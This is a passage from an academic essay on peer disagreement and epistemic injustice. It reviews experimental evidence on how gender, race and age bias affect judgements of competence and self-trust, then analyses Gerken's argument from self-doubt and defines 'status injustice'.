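| Computer | 4 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 55% | 52% |

The value of q is above zero in all 28 experiments, though in one it is only 0.005. The finding that people yield less to partners they expect less of is therefore about as well supported as any in this field. The size of the effect depends a good deal on the setting, and Thye and Kalkhoff found large differences between experiments that they could not explain. Their figures also combine experiments that set expectations by varying a social characteristic with others that used invented test scores or unequal rewards, and the meta-analysis gives no separate effects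 for gender, race or age.

These numbers are harder to interpret as evidence of judged competence. Someone who thinks her partner is more reliable should usually switch when they disagree, unless she feels unusually sure on that round. But in every setting, the formula predicts that the lower-ranked person will keep more than half of her answers. Even participants who expect equal performance keep about two-thirds of theirs in the original set-up, where the equal weight view would suggest about half. So status changes the strength of a general preference for one's own answer, and P(S) does not measure one person's credence that the other is right.

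Researchers also exclude participants who saw through the set-up or didn't care about the task or their partner's opinion. One experiment excluded half its sample, and Thye and Kalkhoff left it out of their analysis. In the rest, a higher exclusion rate went with a lower m but made no difference to q. The exclusions therefore don't seem to create the effect of expectations, but they do seem to remove the people who listen least, who are common in ordinary arguments.

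People's stated opinion of a partner can also differ from how much the partner influences them. In a two-person experiment, participants worked with a teammate who had schizophrenia. How far they resisted the teammate's suggestions did not match how they privately rated the teammate's performance. Someone may sincerely report that a partner did well and still give her answers little weight, or may report it to be polite.

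The evidence on particular characteristics is patchier than the evidence for the formula. One experiment paired young men with young women, and older men with older women, on a perceptual task with no link to either gender. Gender affected influence among the young but not among those over 50, and older participants were harder to influence in general. The experiment doesn't show whether young people discount older people's judgments, because no one had a partner from the other age group. *Behavior Patterns, Performance Expectations, Gender, and Task Focus* replicated a 2010 experiment in which men and women had responded quite differently to the same information about status. The difference did not reappear, and the theory's predictions fit the results better the second time.

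The largest gap in the experimental evidence is probably on how age bias affects judgments of a speaker's competence. *Differing Opportunity* (Lewis, 2026), a digest of new research, describes a study by Alicia Grandey and colleagues in which people rated a middle-aged woman in a workplace meeting. They rated her leadership potential lower when she had visible hot flashes, because they saw her as less assertive and less in control. The ratings recovered when she said that the cause was menopause. The study is good evidence that a sign of age can count against someone, but it measured perceived leadership potential rather than perceived knowledge, and no one had to decide whether she was right.

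### Groups and conversations

In a real group, members can watch each other work, so a capable person has some chance to correct a low first impression. Two field experiments with university students tested how far this happens. The researchers randomly assigned men and women to mixed groups with either a male or a female majority. The first study had 75 groups, and the second had 868 students in 145 six-person groups that met weekly for four months. Groups with a male majority gave women disproportionately little influence and were less likely to choose a woman to represent them. Appointing a woman as leader substantially increased the influence of the other women, even in groups with a male majority.

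Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of existing teams, and four months is much longer than a one-hour laboratory session. But a woman may have little influence because her group fails to notice that she knows the answer, or because it notices and lets someone else decide.

In *Perceived gender and political persuasion*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of a person's apparent gender from that of their writing. They paired Democrats for text conversations about the party's 2020 presidential primary and gave each person an avatar that only their partner could see. Some avatars showed the wrong gender. Men who appeared as women lost influence, but women who appeared as men did not gain any. Men's greater resistance to persuasion and differences in word use both contributed to this result. A simple credibility deficit for women would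 predict the men's loss of influence but not the women's lack of gain. The topic was also partly a matter of political preference, and there may be no competence to misjudge in such matters.

For race, the nearest equivalent is research on whose example people follow. *Racial Attention Deficit* describes earlier experiments in which market traders copied people of their own ethnicity more than others, even when this was against their interest, which led to mispriced assets and bubbles. In the paper's own experiments, working-age White Americans paid less attention to Black peers than to White peers when they could have learned from either. Theories of peer disagreement apply only once a person discovers that she disagrees with a colleague, which she won't do if she never looks at the colleague's answer.

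Race does not always affect these judgments in the same way as gender, however. When researchers had people choose teammates for a joint task, respondents favoured their own racial group, and respondents of every background favoured women. Status characteristics theory predicts that everyone, including members of the lower-ranked group, will prefer the higher-ranked group. The racial choices look more like loyalty to one's own group, and the preference for women contradicts the theory. *Inequality in Face-to-Face Interactions* (2026) reports experiments, in groups of three and six, that tested a combination of this theory and self-categorization theory, which holds that the members who best fit a group's idea of itself have the most influence. Support for the combination was mixed.

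*Racial and Ethnic Status Distinctions and Discrimination* (Manago, Sell and Goar, 2022) reports two experiments on reducing these inequalities in groups of mixed race and ethnicity. In some groups, members had contact with one another beforehand. In others, the experimenters told members that the task required several abilities and that no one person had all of them. Both measures reduced some forms of inequality but not others, so a group that has become friendlier may still not defer to the right person.

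### Identical applications

In hiring experiments, researchers ask assessors directly about an applicant's competence, though the assessors are not in a disagreement with the applicant. The researchers send the same application to many assessors and change only the name. In 1999 Rhea Steinpreis and two colleagues published an early study of this kind with 238 US psychology professors. According to Unsafe Science's *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, the professors favoured the man when the CV was a junior applicant's and showed no bias when it was a senior applicant's.

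In the best-known study, *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues asked 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics to assess an application for a job as laboratory manager. The applicant was named John for 63 of them and Jennifer for the other 64. The professors judged John more competent and more hireable, were more willing to mentor him, and suggested a salary of about $30,200, against about $26,500 for Jennifer. Female professors were as biased as male ones. In the study's analysis, the lower rating of Jennifer's competence accounted for the lower willingness to hire her. This makes it one of the few studies to trace a decision back to a judgement of competence.

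The 2012 study did not replicate. In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, Honeycutt and colleagues repeated it three times with the original materials and more than 1,100 professors from a wider range of universities and subjects. The professors favoured the woman each time, though by less than the original sample had favoured the man. A reviewer of the replication plan, quoted in Unsafe Science, had objected that a single pair of names proves little, since people may respond to something about "John" and "Jennifer" other than gender. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the 2012 study.

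In most of the other recent experiments, assessors also favoured women. Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, count seven experiments on applicants for permanent academic posts and report that assessors preferred the woman in all but one, the Steinpreis study. In one of the other six, their own from 2015, 871 US professors preferred the woman by two to one, although male economists had no preference. The count leaves out the 2012 study, because a laboratory manager does not hold an academic post. It also leaves out an experiment by Asia Eaton and colleagues on candidates for temporary research positions, in which physicists favoured men and biologists showed no gender bias.

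Assessors may prefer to hire women without thinking them more competent. They may want another woman in a department that has few, or they may guess what the study is about. Some of the experiments asked about competence separately. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues expected their 775 Nordic academics to rate men higher, but the academics rated women higher on both competence and hireability. In a larger sample, Heike Solga and colleagues (2023) also found an advantage for women, of 0.13 standard deviations on perceived qualification and 0.19 on whether to invite the candidate to an interview. So the preference seems to come partly from a wish to hire women and partly from a slightly higher estimate of their ability.

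The earlier studies may have found the opposite because evaluators rely more on bias when a record is thin or ambiguous, which would fit the Steinpreis result for junior applicants. But Honeycutt and colleagues used the same middling application as the original study and found the reverse, so ambiguity alone can't explain the difference between those two. Either academics' attitudes changed within a few years or the first sample gave a misleading result, as samples as small as 127 often do.

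Lee Jussim, the psychologist who writes Unsafe Science and a co-author of the replication, argues that over 95 per cent of the experimental evidence shows bias against men, because the studies that found this bias had far more participants. His total counts 9,054 participants for one study that Ceci and Williams list with 1,882, though the share is still about 93 per cent with the lower number. Adding up participants is a more serious problem, because it treats a laboratory manager in Ohio and a professor in Oslo as the same case. A large sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't show that a result about one job applies to another.

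Hiring figures from 89 US research universities agree with the recent experiments. In biology, for example, women made up 26 per cent of applicants and received 34 per cent of offers. Women with doctorates were less likely than men with doctorates to apply, so those who did may have been stronger on average, and the figures therefore can't show how hiring committees judged equal candidates. Taken together, though, the research means that academic hiring can no longer be cited as a clear example of women's competence being underrated. It is still weak evidence of how people judge women's competence in a seminar or at a dinner table, where they have no CV to read and aren't being careful.

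There are fewer such experiments on race. Eaton and colleagues varied race and gender across eight versions of one CV, which 251 professors rated. Physicists rated Black and Latino candidates as less competent than White and Asian ones. Biologists rated Black candidates as less competent than Asian ones. Professors in both fields found women more likeable than men, even though the physicists thought women less competent, so measuring only liking could easily suggest the wrong direction of bias. By contrast, Stewart-Williams, in *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, discusses a study by Wu and Dasgupta in which science professors favoured Black and female candidates. That result may not hold today or in places with weaker norms about diversity. Stewart-Williams guesses that it would, because government rules have changed but professors' attitudes probably haven't.

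*What Happens Before?*, the largest experiment in this group, tested how over 6,500 US professors in 89 disciplines responded to identical emails from fictional students who wanted to discuss research. The professors were more responsive to White men than to women and ethnic minorities taken together. This is good evidence of unequal access, which is a harm in itself, but it doesn't show what the professors believed. A professor who ignores an email may doubt the student's ability or may prefer students like himself.

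### Ratings compared with results

Hiring experiments with fictional applicants can show that assessors rate equal candidates differently, but not which rating is wrong, because a fictional applicant has no true level of competence. If professors give John a 5 and Jennifer a 4 for the same record, John may have a credibility excess while Jennifer gets the rating the record warrants. To tell which rating is wrong, researchers need an independent measure of the person's competence.

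Marcos Rangel and Ying Shi, in a 2026 paper that Lewis also summarises, compared North Carolina teachers' assessments of their fourth- and fifth-grade pupils with the pupils' scores on tests whose graders didn't know who the pupils were. Some teachers happened to start their careers in classrooms where White pupils arrived with much higher scores than Black pupils. These teachers later rated Black pupils lower, relative to their White classmates, than the blind scores supported. Early experience of strong Black pupils did little to raise teachers' later ratings of Black pupils.

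This study comes closer than any hiring study to providing the evidence about competence that the philosophical argument requires. The teachers had daily contact with each child for a year, yet a belief they formed from one class still affected their view of another. The study also suggests how a prejudice can start from real observations and then outlast the evidence for it. It does not cover disagreement, however, since ten-year-olds do not usually dispute their grades by offering a rival assessment.

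In an experiment with professional investors who manage money for governments, universities and charities, participants rated strong funds higher when a White team led them than when a Black team did. With weak funds, they preferred the Black-led team. Their ratings followed performance less closely when the team was Black, as one would expect if they relied more on a general impression and less on the record. Because these investors seldom put money into weak funds, only the underrating of strong Black-led teams was likely to affect anyone's business.

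For gender, the clearest comparison of this sort comes from teaching. *Exploring Gender Bias in Six Key Domains of Academic Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a review by Ceci, Williams and the economist Shulamit Kahn, who had spent years on opposite sides of the debate about bias. They agreed that both male and female students rate female academics lower than male ones, although they learn as much from them. Ceci and Williams now put only modest confidence in the finding. In one US experiment, students gave a lecture lower marks when a woman delivered it, but a larger Swedish study did not replicate this. Student ratings also combine what students think the lecturer knows with how much they enjoyed the course.

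### The dispute over implicit bias

Many researchers explain results like these by implicit bias, meaning associations that affect judgement automatically, whether or not the person endorses them. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words rather than pleasant ones gets a score that indicates a preference for White people. Supporters regard the research as a basis for public action, and *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* presents it as a starting point for reducing racial inequality in the United States. Critics doubt that the scores predict how people behave.

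Axt and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, brought together researchers from different sides to test how well indirect measures predict discrimination among 2,114 White Americans. Feraco reports in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* that the participants completed four indirect measures, four questionnaires about their racial attitudes and four tasks in which they could discriminate. The questionnaires explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discrimination. The indirect measures explained about 2.5 per cent more, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.16. They predicted discrimination somewhat better among people with less self-control or less desire to avoid prejudice, as one would expect if they measure an automatic bias.

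We can infer very little about any one person from an effect of that size, though it could add up over thousands of decisions. The collaborators think the results allow both an optimistic and a pessimistic interpretation. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) takes the pessimistic one. It argues that different implicit measures agree poorly with one another, and that once researchers allow for measurement error, a model with a single racial attitude often fits the data as well as a model with separate implicit and explicit ones. It also objects that the collaboration included no critic trained in psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement.

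The idea that people cannot detect these biases in themselves is also in doubt, because participants can often predict their own test scores with high accuracy. However, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* points out that the tests used familiar targets such as racial groups, so participants may have worked out a likely score from general knowledge instead of sensing their own reaction. Both points matter for the sceptical argument that some philosophers base on implicit bias, but they don't affect the behavioural findings above, since a teacher can underrate a pupil whatever the mechanism is.

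Most of this dispute concerns whether people like one race more than another, which is different from whether they think one more competent. Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2019), in *Status Characteristics, Implicit Bias, and the Production of Racial Inequality*, tried to measure beliefs about status with a version of the test that used words for high and low status instead of pleasant and unpleasant ones. They found that these implicit beliefs, combined with people's sense of what "most people" think, affected how far participants let a partner influence them. That would link implicit bias directly to disagreement, but Bursell and Olsson (2020), in *On the Methodological Difficulty of Identifying Implicit Racial Beliefs and Stereotypes*, point out that the analysis did not separate the status of the words from how positive or negative they are. A participant who simply felt warmer towards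 White people could have got the same score as one who thought them more capable.

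## Misjudging one's own competence

The experiments described so far concern how people judge others. Each party to a disagreement also has to judge her own competence, and misjudging it matters just as much. If Beth is the better archivist but thinks she is only Alan's equal, she gives her own answer a credence of 0.50 when it warrants 0.69. She makes this mistake even if Alan has no prejudice and has never underrated her.

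### How other people's treatment shapes self-trust

Philosophers call a person's trust in her own judgement intellectual self-trust. Jones (2021) holds in *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust* that it consists partly in what a person counts as a reason to revise a view, reopen a question, defer or withhold judgement. People with too much self-trust seldom see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere. Self-trust is well calibrated when it roughly tracks competence. On this account, someone could sincerely say that she is right 80 per cent of the time and still have too little self-trust, because she reopens the question whenever anyone looks doubtful.

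Jones also describes how other people's trust can improve both confidence and competence. Someone who knows that her colleagues will take her seriously has a reason to do her best work, so she checks her claims and thinks before passing on what others have told her. Her self-trust rises when they agree with her, and also when they challenge her in a way that treats her view as worth answering, which Greenleaf did not do for Marge. Fricker thinks that repeated disbelief, by contrast, can wear down a person's intellectual confidence or stop it from developing.

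Being trusted by others doesn't guarantee that a person's self-trust is well calibrated, because it may have been too high to begin with. Jones borrows an example from Nadja El Kassar of a misogynist who goes online, finds his views endorsed and learns better ways to resist counter-evidence. Tanesini traces bad self-trust to self-esteem. She distinguishes a healthy form of self-trust, confident optimism, from arrogant, timid and servile forms, in which people focus on their own vulnerability instead of the question. If she is right, a person's track record may not be enough to cure their self-doubt or arrogance.

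According to DiMarco, Nancy Daukas thinks that to be trustworthy, a speaker must be sincere and accurate and must also judge the limits of what she knows and whether it is relevant to the occasion. An honest man who overestimates his knowledge is therefore a less trustworthy informant than he seems. By the same reasoning, a woman who underestimates hers also falls short of this standard, since she hedges or holds back claims that others could safely rely on. DiMarco adds that scientists often can't judge the limits and relevance of their knowledge on their own.

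In *When Difference Makes A Difference*, Wylie (2006) reports that Daukas also recommends "methodological humility", which involves recognising that people in less privileged positions may understand inequality better because they have experienced it. This is good advice for someone with too much self-trust, but a person who already underrates herself may take it as one more reason to defer to others. Both need the same virtue, a habit of correcting their self-assessment whether it is too high or too low.

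### Who puts an answer forward

In *Evidence on Self-Stereotyping and the Contribution of Ideas* (2014), the economist Katherine Coffman tested whether stereotypes affect people's willingness to use what they know. She gave 460 participants at Ohio State University a quiz with five questions in each of six categories. On average, participants thought that women knew more about art and pop culture, and that men knew more about environmental science, history, geography and especially sports.

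Coffman then put the participants in anonymous pairs and gave them new questions. Each partner chose an answer and a place in a queue, from 1 to 4, and the computer submitted the answer of whoever was nearer the front. Both partners gained a point for a correct answer and lost a quarter of a point for a wrong one. They could not talk to each other, so nobody had to fear being ignored or interrupted.

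Participants also guessed whether they had scored higher than their partner on the first quiz. Only 16 per cent of women thought they had the top score in sports, although 55 per cent had it. Only 32 per cent of men thought they had the top score in art, although 61 per cent had it. Ties presumably counted as top scores for both partners. Among people with the same score, women were 42 percentage points less likely than men to think they had come top in sports, 25 points less likely in geography and 13 in history. In art and pop culture they were 21 points more likely.

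People were also less willing to put their answers forward in categories associated with the other sex. Among those who had scored four out of five in a male-typed category, women missed the chance to submit a correct answer about 34 per cent of the time, and men about 22 per cent. Among those with perfect scores, it was about 29 per cent for women and 15 per cent for men. Across the whole experiment, when someone missed such a chance, the pair usually submitted a wrong answer.

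People held back mostly because they doubted themselves, and hardly at all because they thought highly of their partner. When they rated their own chance of being right one standard deviation higher, they moved forward by about 0.8 places in the queue. A similar change in their rating of their partner moved them by less than a tenth of a place.

Given what they believed, the participants behaved sensibly, since the partner who was more confident about a question supplied the answer about 90 per cent of the time. Coffman suggests that people who are unsure of their performance use their own gender as evidence of it, much as an employer might use a group average. But the real differences in knowledge between men and women don't seem large enough to justify this. When Coffman took a full point off everyone's score in the categories associated with the other sex, the results hardly changed.

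A gap in confidence doesn't by itself show who is mistaken. In later experiments reported in *Beliefs about Gender* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2019), both men and women overestimated their ability, by amounts that varied across categories. The difficulty of the task caused part of the error, but stereotypes also contributed to the gender gaps in self-confidence. The working-paper version reports that women estimated their own and other people's ability more accurately than men did, and that stereotypes predicted men's beliefs about themselves especially well. So when men are more confident than equally able women, the men's overconfidence may explain much of the difference. If so, telling the women to be equally confident would give them the same error.

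### Norms about assertiveness

People also learn how confident to sound from what their community rewards. Gerken imagines a society in which pundits comment on every subject with an authority they don't have. If they gain from this and lose little when they are wrong, they will keep doing it. Well-informed citizens will then meet many people who seem to be their peers but aren't, and will doubt themselves more than they should.

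Such rewards may not be equally available to everyone. Alice Eagly's social role theory, which Coffman discusses, holds that gender roles describe how men and women behave and prescribe how they should. A man who speaks firmly about football is doing what people expect of him, but a woman who does the same may meet disapproval, which gives her a reason to sound tentative even when she is sure. If her listeners take firmness as a sign of knowledge, they will underrate her and be less likely to give her the serious responses that, on Jones's account, help people trust themselves.

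Coffman's results offer limited support for this explanation. Differences in confidence accounted for the whole gender gap in art and pop culture. In the male-typed categories, women still held back somewhat more than equally confident men. Coffman mentions prescriptive roles as a possible reason but calls this speculative. In some sessions, participants were photographed and knew that their partner would see the photograph along with their answers. This made no significant difference to either sex, although fear of disapproval should have made women more reluctant. But a stranger's disapproval in a laboratory matters little compared with a colleague's, which may prevent a promotion.

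### Lower confidence or lower competence

Bad treatment might also make people less competent, in which case a modest view of their own ability would be correct. One proposed mechanism is stereotype threat, in which people do worse on a task because they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. In 2005, Michael Johns and two colleagues found that women did worse on a mathematics test when the experimenters presented it as a measure of gender differences.

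The effect has not replicated well. The *Registered Replication Report* on that experiment combined eight direct replications, with 1,502 participants in total. Among the 822 women, the effect was virtually zero. Women scored about 0.37 standard deviations lower than men, but the threatening description did not increase the gap.

Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2019), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, tested for the effect in a large sample of Dutch high school students and also found none overall. FORRT's *Stereotype Threat*, a textbook chapter, notes that a null result among Dutch children doesn't rule out the effect elsewhere, because Dutch girls may not hold the stereotype or may not worry about confirming it.

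In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, the psychologist Mary Murphy makes a broader defence along these lines, arguing that the effect depends on time and place and that stereotypes about women's mathematical ability have weakened. Both claims may be true, but the theory becomes very hard to test if researchers can attribute every failed replication to a change in the stereotype. They would need to measure the stereotype separately and show that the effect appears where the stereotype is strong. The replications concern women and mathematics, so they don't settle whether stereotypes about race have a similar effect.

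Prejudice can reduce people's performance in other ways. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (de Bruin 2025) discusses a study by Dylan Glover and colleagues of cashiers in a French grocery chain. Cashiers of North African and sub-Saharan origin scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers when they worked under prejudiced managers. The researchers had expected to find stereotype threat, but concluded that the cashiers more likely performed worse because these managers avoided them and so supervised them less. The cashiers did not report feeling less liked or less confident in their abilities.

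This is evidence against assuming that prejudice always damages people's confidence. It is weaker evidence about open contempt, because the cashiers may not have noticed anything hurtful. De Bruin thinks that this self-fulfilling kind of prejudice can lower confidence and competence together, leaving no mismatch between them. He also distinguishes confidence in one's abilities from the sense that one has something to contribute. A person may know that she is good at her work and still stop offering her opinion because the people in charge ignore it.

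### The Argument from Self-Doubt

Disagreement can itself create self-doubt, and Gerken sets out an argument about what happens to a belief when it does. The argument concerns robust disagreements. In these, both parties know the outlines of each other's evidence and reasoning, and neither changes her mind after thinking it over. Neither has a reason to reject the other's view that is independent of the dispute. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

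- **D1.** Someone who responds rationally to a robust disagreement with an apparent peer doubts her own judgement on the matter.
- **D2.** When someone rationally doubts her judgement in this way, her warranted belief often loses some or all of its warrant.
- **D3.** So when someone responds rationally to such a disagreement, her warranted belief often loses some or all of its warrant.

The word "often" complicates the logic, because what is often true of a group may rarely be true of one part of it. Most birds fly, for example, but penguins don't. Similarly, rational self-doubt might often reduce warrant but rarely do so when it comes from a disagreement. Gerken avoids this problem by applying D2 specifically to self-doubt in robust disagreements with apparent peers.

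Jennifer Lackey's work suggests objecting to D1 on the grounds that a person should not doubt herself merely because someone appears to be her peer, unless she can reasonably suppose that he is one. Gerken replies that his definition already covers this, since nobody counts as an apparent peer if obvious signs make it irrational to regard him as one. But a lack of obvious warning signs is a low standard. A man can meet it without any relevant evidence of competence, if he seems well informed only because he is confident and belongs to a group that people associate with expertise. D1 is more plausible when the appearance rests on good evidence, such as a past record or a place on a conference programme. It is least plausible when the appearance comes from a stereotype, which is when the argument matters for injustice.

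Gerken defends D2 only briefly, as plausible on any account of warrant. Whether D2 is plausible depends on what "doubt" means. If doubting a judgement means checking it again, D1 is easy to accept, but D2 is harder to defend, because a check that confirms your judgement may leave your belief as well supported as before. If doubting means becoming less confident, D2 is hard to deny, since confidence should match warrant. But D1 is then much the same as conciliationism, so defenders of the steadfast view will reject it in some cases. Both premises are most convincing when a person checks her reasoning and still can't tell whether she or the other person made a mistake. Christensen's example of the drug that may have impaired his algebra supports D2 in such cases, because he should lose confidence even if the drug didn't affect his reasoning.

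D3 is not bad in itself, because self-doubt gives people a reason to look for mistakes. At the restaurant, it would lead the two friends to check the bill. D3 becomes a problem when the person who doubts herself is the epistemic superior.

### How deference confirms the stereotype

Suppose years of dismissal have left a woman underconfident, and she considers herself the peer of a man who knows less than she does. When they disagree, she responds as D1 requires and doubts her judgement. Her belief then loses warrant, although she was right about the matter and reasoned well about the disagreement. If she had viewed her competence accurately, she would have had much less reason for doubt.

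Whether her response is rational depends on how she came to rate herself. If biased teachers gave her poor marks and she had no reason to suspect them, her low self-assessment fits her evidence. But if she has an excellent record and can't bring herself to believe it, her self-doubt is unreasonable from the start, and the argument doesn't apply. What she should do if she suspects that others have underrated her is a separate problem.

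Experience might be expected to correct her mistake, but this doesn't always happen. Suppose that Beth is right about 90 per cent of letters and Alan about 70 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that Beth is convinced that Alan is right 90 per cent of the time. They disagree about 34 letters in a hundred, because Beth alone is right about 27 and Alan alone about 7. If Beth's own reliability is r, she expects them to disagree at a rate of

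0.9(1 − r) + 0.1r = 0.9 − 0.8r.

This equals 0.34 only when r is 0.7, so the more letters they compare, the surer she becomes that she is right 70 per cent of the time. She has swapped their true reliabilities. When they disagree, she gives her own answer a credence of about 0.21, although it warrants 0.79. This can happen without anyone underrating Beth first, as long as she overrates Alan and neither of them can test the letters. A credibility excess for one person can therefore produce undue self-doubt in another, as Gerken also argues.

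Other people see only that she defers. Gerken points out that the stereotype leads them to expect this, so they may lower their opinion of her further. More people will then seem to be her peers, and disagreements with them will give her more reasons to doubt herself and defer again. Fricker sees something similar in Marge, who starts to contradict herself and lose control of her emotions after people repeatedly dismiss her suspicions. Greenleaf can then cite her behaviour as evidence that she is unreliable, though he had no such evidence when he first dismissed her.

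Coffman's experiment supports one step in this circle. After seeing which answers each partner had supplied, participants said who knew more about each category. In the male-typed categories, they chose women less often than men with the same scores. The gap was about the same whether or not participants had seen a photograph of their partner, so Coffman attributes it to how often women put answers forward rather than to prejudice in their partners. An unprejudiced observer may therefore still underrate someone who holds back.

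The evidence for the circle as a whole is weaker. Coffman measured only one short session and did not test whether lack of recognition made anyone less confident afterwards. The French cashiers kept their confidence under prejudiced managers. The circle can also break if someone can check the answers or if a person has other colleagues who take her seriously.

### Conceding more than equal weight asks

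If people tend to overrate themselves, perhaps they should give other people's opinions more weight than their own. Suppose you rate your own reliability and a friend's at 0.8, but you know that people like you usually overrate themselves by 0.1 on such questions. Your best estimate of your own reliability is then 0.7, so your friend is probably slightly more reliable than you. When the two of you disagree, you should give your answer a credence of about 0.37, not 0.50.

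This conclusion is compatible with the equal weight view, which leaves open how good a judge each person is. You concede more than half only because you have changed your estimate of yourself. You would need a different correction if you had also overrated your friend. For example, if you had overrated both of you by 0.1, you would still be peers.

The argument therefore needs evidence that the bias favours you over the other person. Betts draws the more cautious conclusion from research on bias that nobody should be confident of having correctly identified a peer. He argues that biases distort people's judgements of their own and others' abilities, and that introspection can't reveal when this has happened. This gives everyone a reason to distrust how they rank themselves against others, but it doesn't show whether they rank themselves too high or too low.

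Lowering one's self-rating to allow for self-serving bias makes matters worse for someone who already underrates herself. Suppose again that Beth has a reliability of 0.9 but rates herself at 0.8, the same as Alan. Her credence in her own answer is then 0.50, which is already too low. If she lowers her self-rating to 0.7 to allow for bias, her credence drops to 0.37. She should have raised her self-rating to 0.9 instead.

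A blanket rule to concede more will therefore move some people further from the truth. Coffman's data show that the same person may need different corrections on different subjects. For example, a woman who underrates herself on sports may not do so on pop culture. Feeling undervalued is not a good reason for an exemption, because an overconfident man may feel undervalued too. Gender and subject give a rough idea of the likely error, but group averages can be wrong about an individual. Scored answers are better evidence, if there are enough of them and people believe them. When Coffman told some participants which categories they had come top in, based on five questions per category, they became only slightly more willing to put their answers forward.

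## When a misjudgement is an injustice

People rank one another wrongly for many reasons, and many of these mistakes, like that of the parent with the well-read six-year-old, wrong nobody. Greenleaf, however, seems to treat Marge unjustly. Call this kind of wrong a status injustice. A party to a disagreement suffers one when two conditions hold:

- Someone ranks her lower, relative to another party, than the available evidence about how well placed they are to answer the question warrants.
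- He does so because of her social identity.

The person who ranks her may be her opponent or an onlooker deciding whom to believe.

Because a ranking compares two people, someone can be ranked too low even though nobody underrates her. In an example from Lackey's *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), the men on a research team judge their female colleagues correctly but overrate themselves and one another, so they dismiss a woman's view when it conflicts with a man's. Suppose a man and a woman on the team both have a reliability of 0.8, but a colleague rates her at 0.8 and him at 0.9. If they give opposite answers to a yes/no question, the formula from the archivists' case gives her answer a credence of about 0.31, although it warrants 0.50.

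### Neighbouring wrongs

An innocent error fails the second condition. Fricker imagines someone who does a hasty web search and mistakes a philosopher who works on medical ethics for a medical scientist. He then gives too little weight to what she says about moral philosophy. He has been careless, but Fricker thinks he does her no injustice.

Testimonial injustice overlaps with status injustice, but either can occur without the other. The jurors, for example, doubt Tom Robinson's honesty, not his competence. Even a prejudice about competence doesn't always produce a status injustice. Pettigrew (2023), in *What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?*, describes Cal, a visitor to Glasgow who can't tell whether the station is to his left or his right. Elspeth, who lives there, tells him it is to the right. His evidence supports 85 per cent confidence that she is correct, and he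 would have been that confident in a man's answer. But he thinks women are bad at directions, so he is only 70 per cent confident.

In a variation, Elspeth wears the badge of a mountaineering society. Cal's evidence now supports 99 per cent confidence in her word, but his prejudice limits him to 90. His own sense of direction is only average, so he still rightly treats her as his superior, and she suffers a testimonial injustice but no status injustice. She would also suffer a status injustice if an equally good male mountaineer pointed the other way. Cal would trust the man's word to 99 per cent and hers to 90, which makes the odds 11 to 1 in the man's favour when they should be even.

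Fricker's account mainly concerns assertions. Christopher Hookway argued in 2010 that people also take part in inquiry by asking questions, suggesting ideas and raising alternatives, and that something like testimonial injustice affects these contributions too. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, adopts this wider view. Someone can suffer Hookway's injustice before any disagreement starts, if nobody takes up her questions. A group may also welcome a woman's questions but still rank her below a less competent man when the two disagree.

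Patrick Bondy's concept of argumentative injustice, also from 2010, covers cases where an arguer's social identity leads listeners to trust an argument too little or too much. A status injustice can occur without an argument. The friends at the restaurant had only two numbers to compare, and one friend could have ranked the other too low before either showed any working. A listener can also assess a woman's argument fairly, find it inconclusive, and then rank her too low when deciding how much weight to give her overall judgement.

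### The argument that it is an epistemic injustice

The case for counting status injustice among the wrongs people suffer as knowers runs as follows:

- **J1.** In a status injustice, someone ranks a party to a disagreement below what the evidence warrants.
- **J2.** The cause is her social identity and not evidence about how well placed she is.
- **J3.** Ranking someone too low for that reason wrongs her as an epistemic subject, that is, as someone who can know things and reason about them with others.
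- **J4.** So a status injustice is an epistemic injustice.

J1 and J2 follow from the definition, so a critic can only deny that they fit a particular case. J2 becomes awkward when a person's identity is itself evidence of what she is likely to know, as with some accurate stereotypes. J3 is the premise that needs a defence. *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* (Crawford 2021) offers some support for it by looking at what people regret. Someone who realises that prejudice made him discount a speaker feels that he treated her unfairly, as well as regretting that he missed a truth.

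An objection to J3 is that people don't owe everyone an accurate judgement. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, describes Zara, who has too much news to read and skips an article because its author calls himself a "committed tea-partier". She knows little about the Tea Party, a right-leaning American movement, beyond some offensive placards, but the author is reliable on his subject. Maitra thinks Zara may deprive herself of knowledge but does him no injustice. Jurors, by contrast, have committed to weighing what each witness says, and Greenleaf is almost family to Marge. Maitra adds that the speaker's stake in being believed might also explain the difference.

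Pettigrew has the opposite intuition about a similar case. A viewer who sees a stranger from a distant country testify on television, and discounts her word out of prejudice, wrongs her even though he will never affect her life. Perhaps Zara is judged more leniently because people choose their politics, and a political label is some evidence of a writer's judgement about politics. But Maitra also excuses a commuter who dismisses a fellow passenger for his strong Southern accent, and that explanation doesn't apply to the commuter's case.

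Arguments between two people are easier to judge than these cases. Zara, for example, never engages with the author. When someone disputes another person's view to her face and expects her to reconsider, he is already comparing her judgement with his own, and she can reasonably demand that he do so fairly. J3 is more doubtful when applied to an onlooker who has no duty to judge either party.

### Whether it takes prejudice

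On Fricker's account, a prejudice resists counter-evidence because the person has some emotional investment in it. Maitra discusses Fricker's example of Solomon, who grows up in an isolated community where he never meets a woman who does much abstract thinking, and whose library holds only books by men. His belief that women can't think abstractly may be an honest mistake. It becomes a prejudice if he leaves and meets women who refute it, but still believes it out of contempt.

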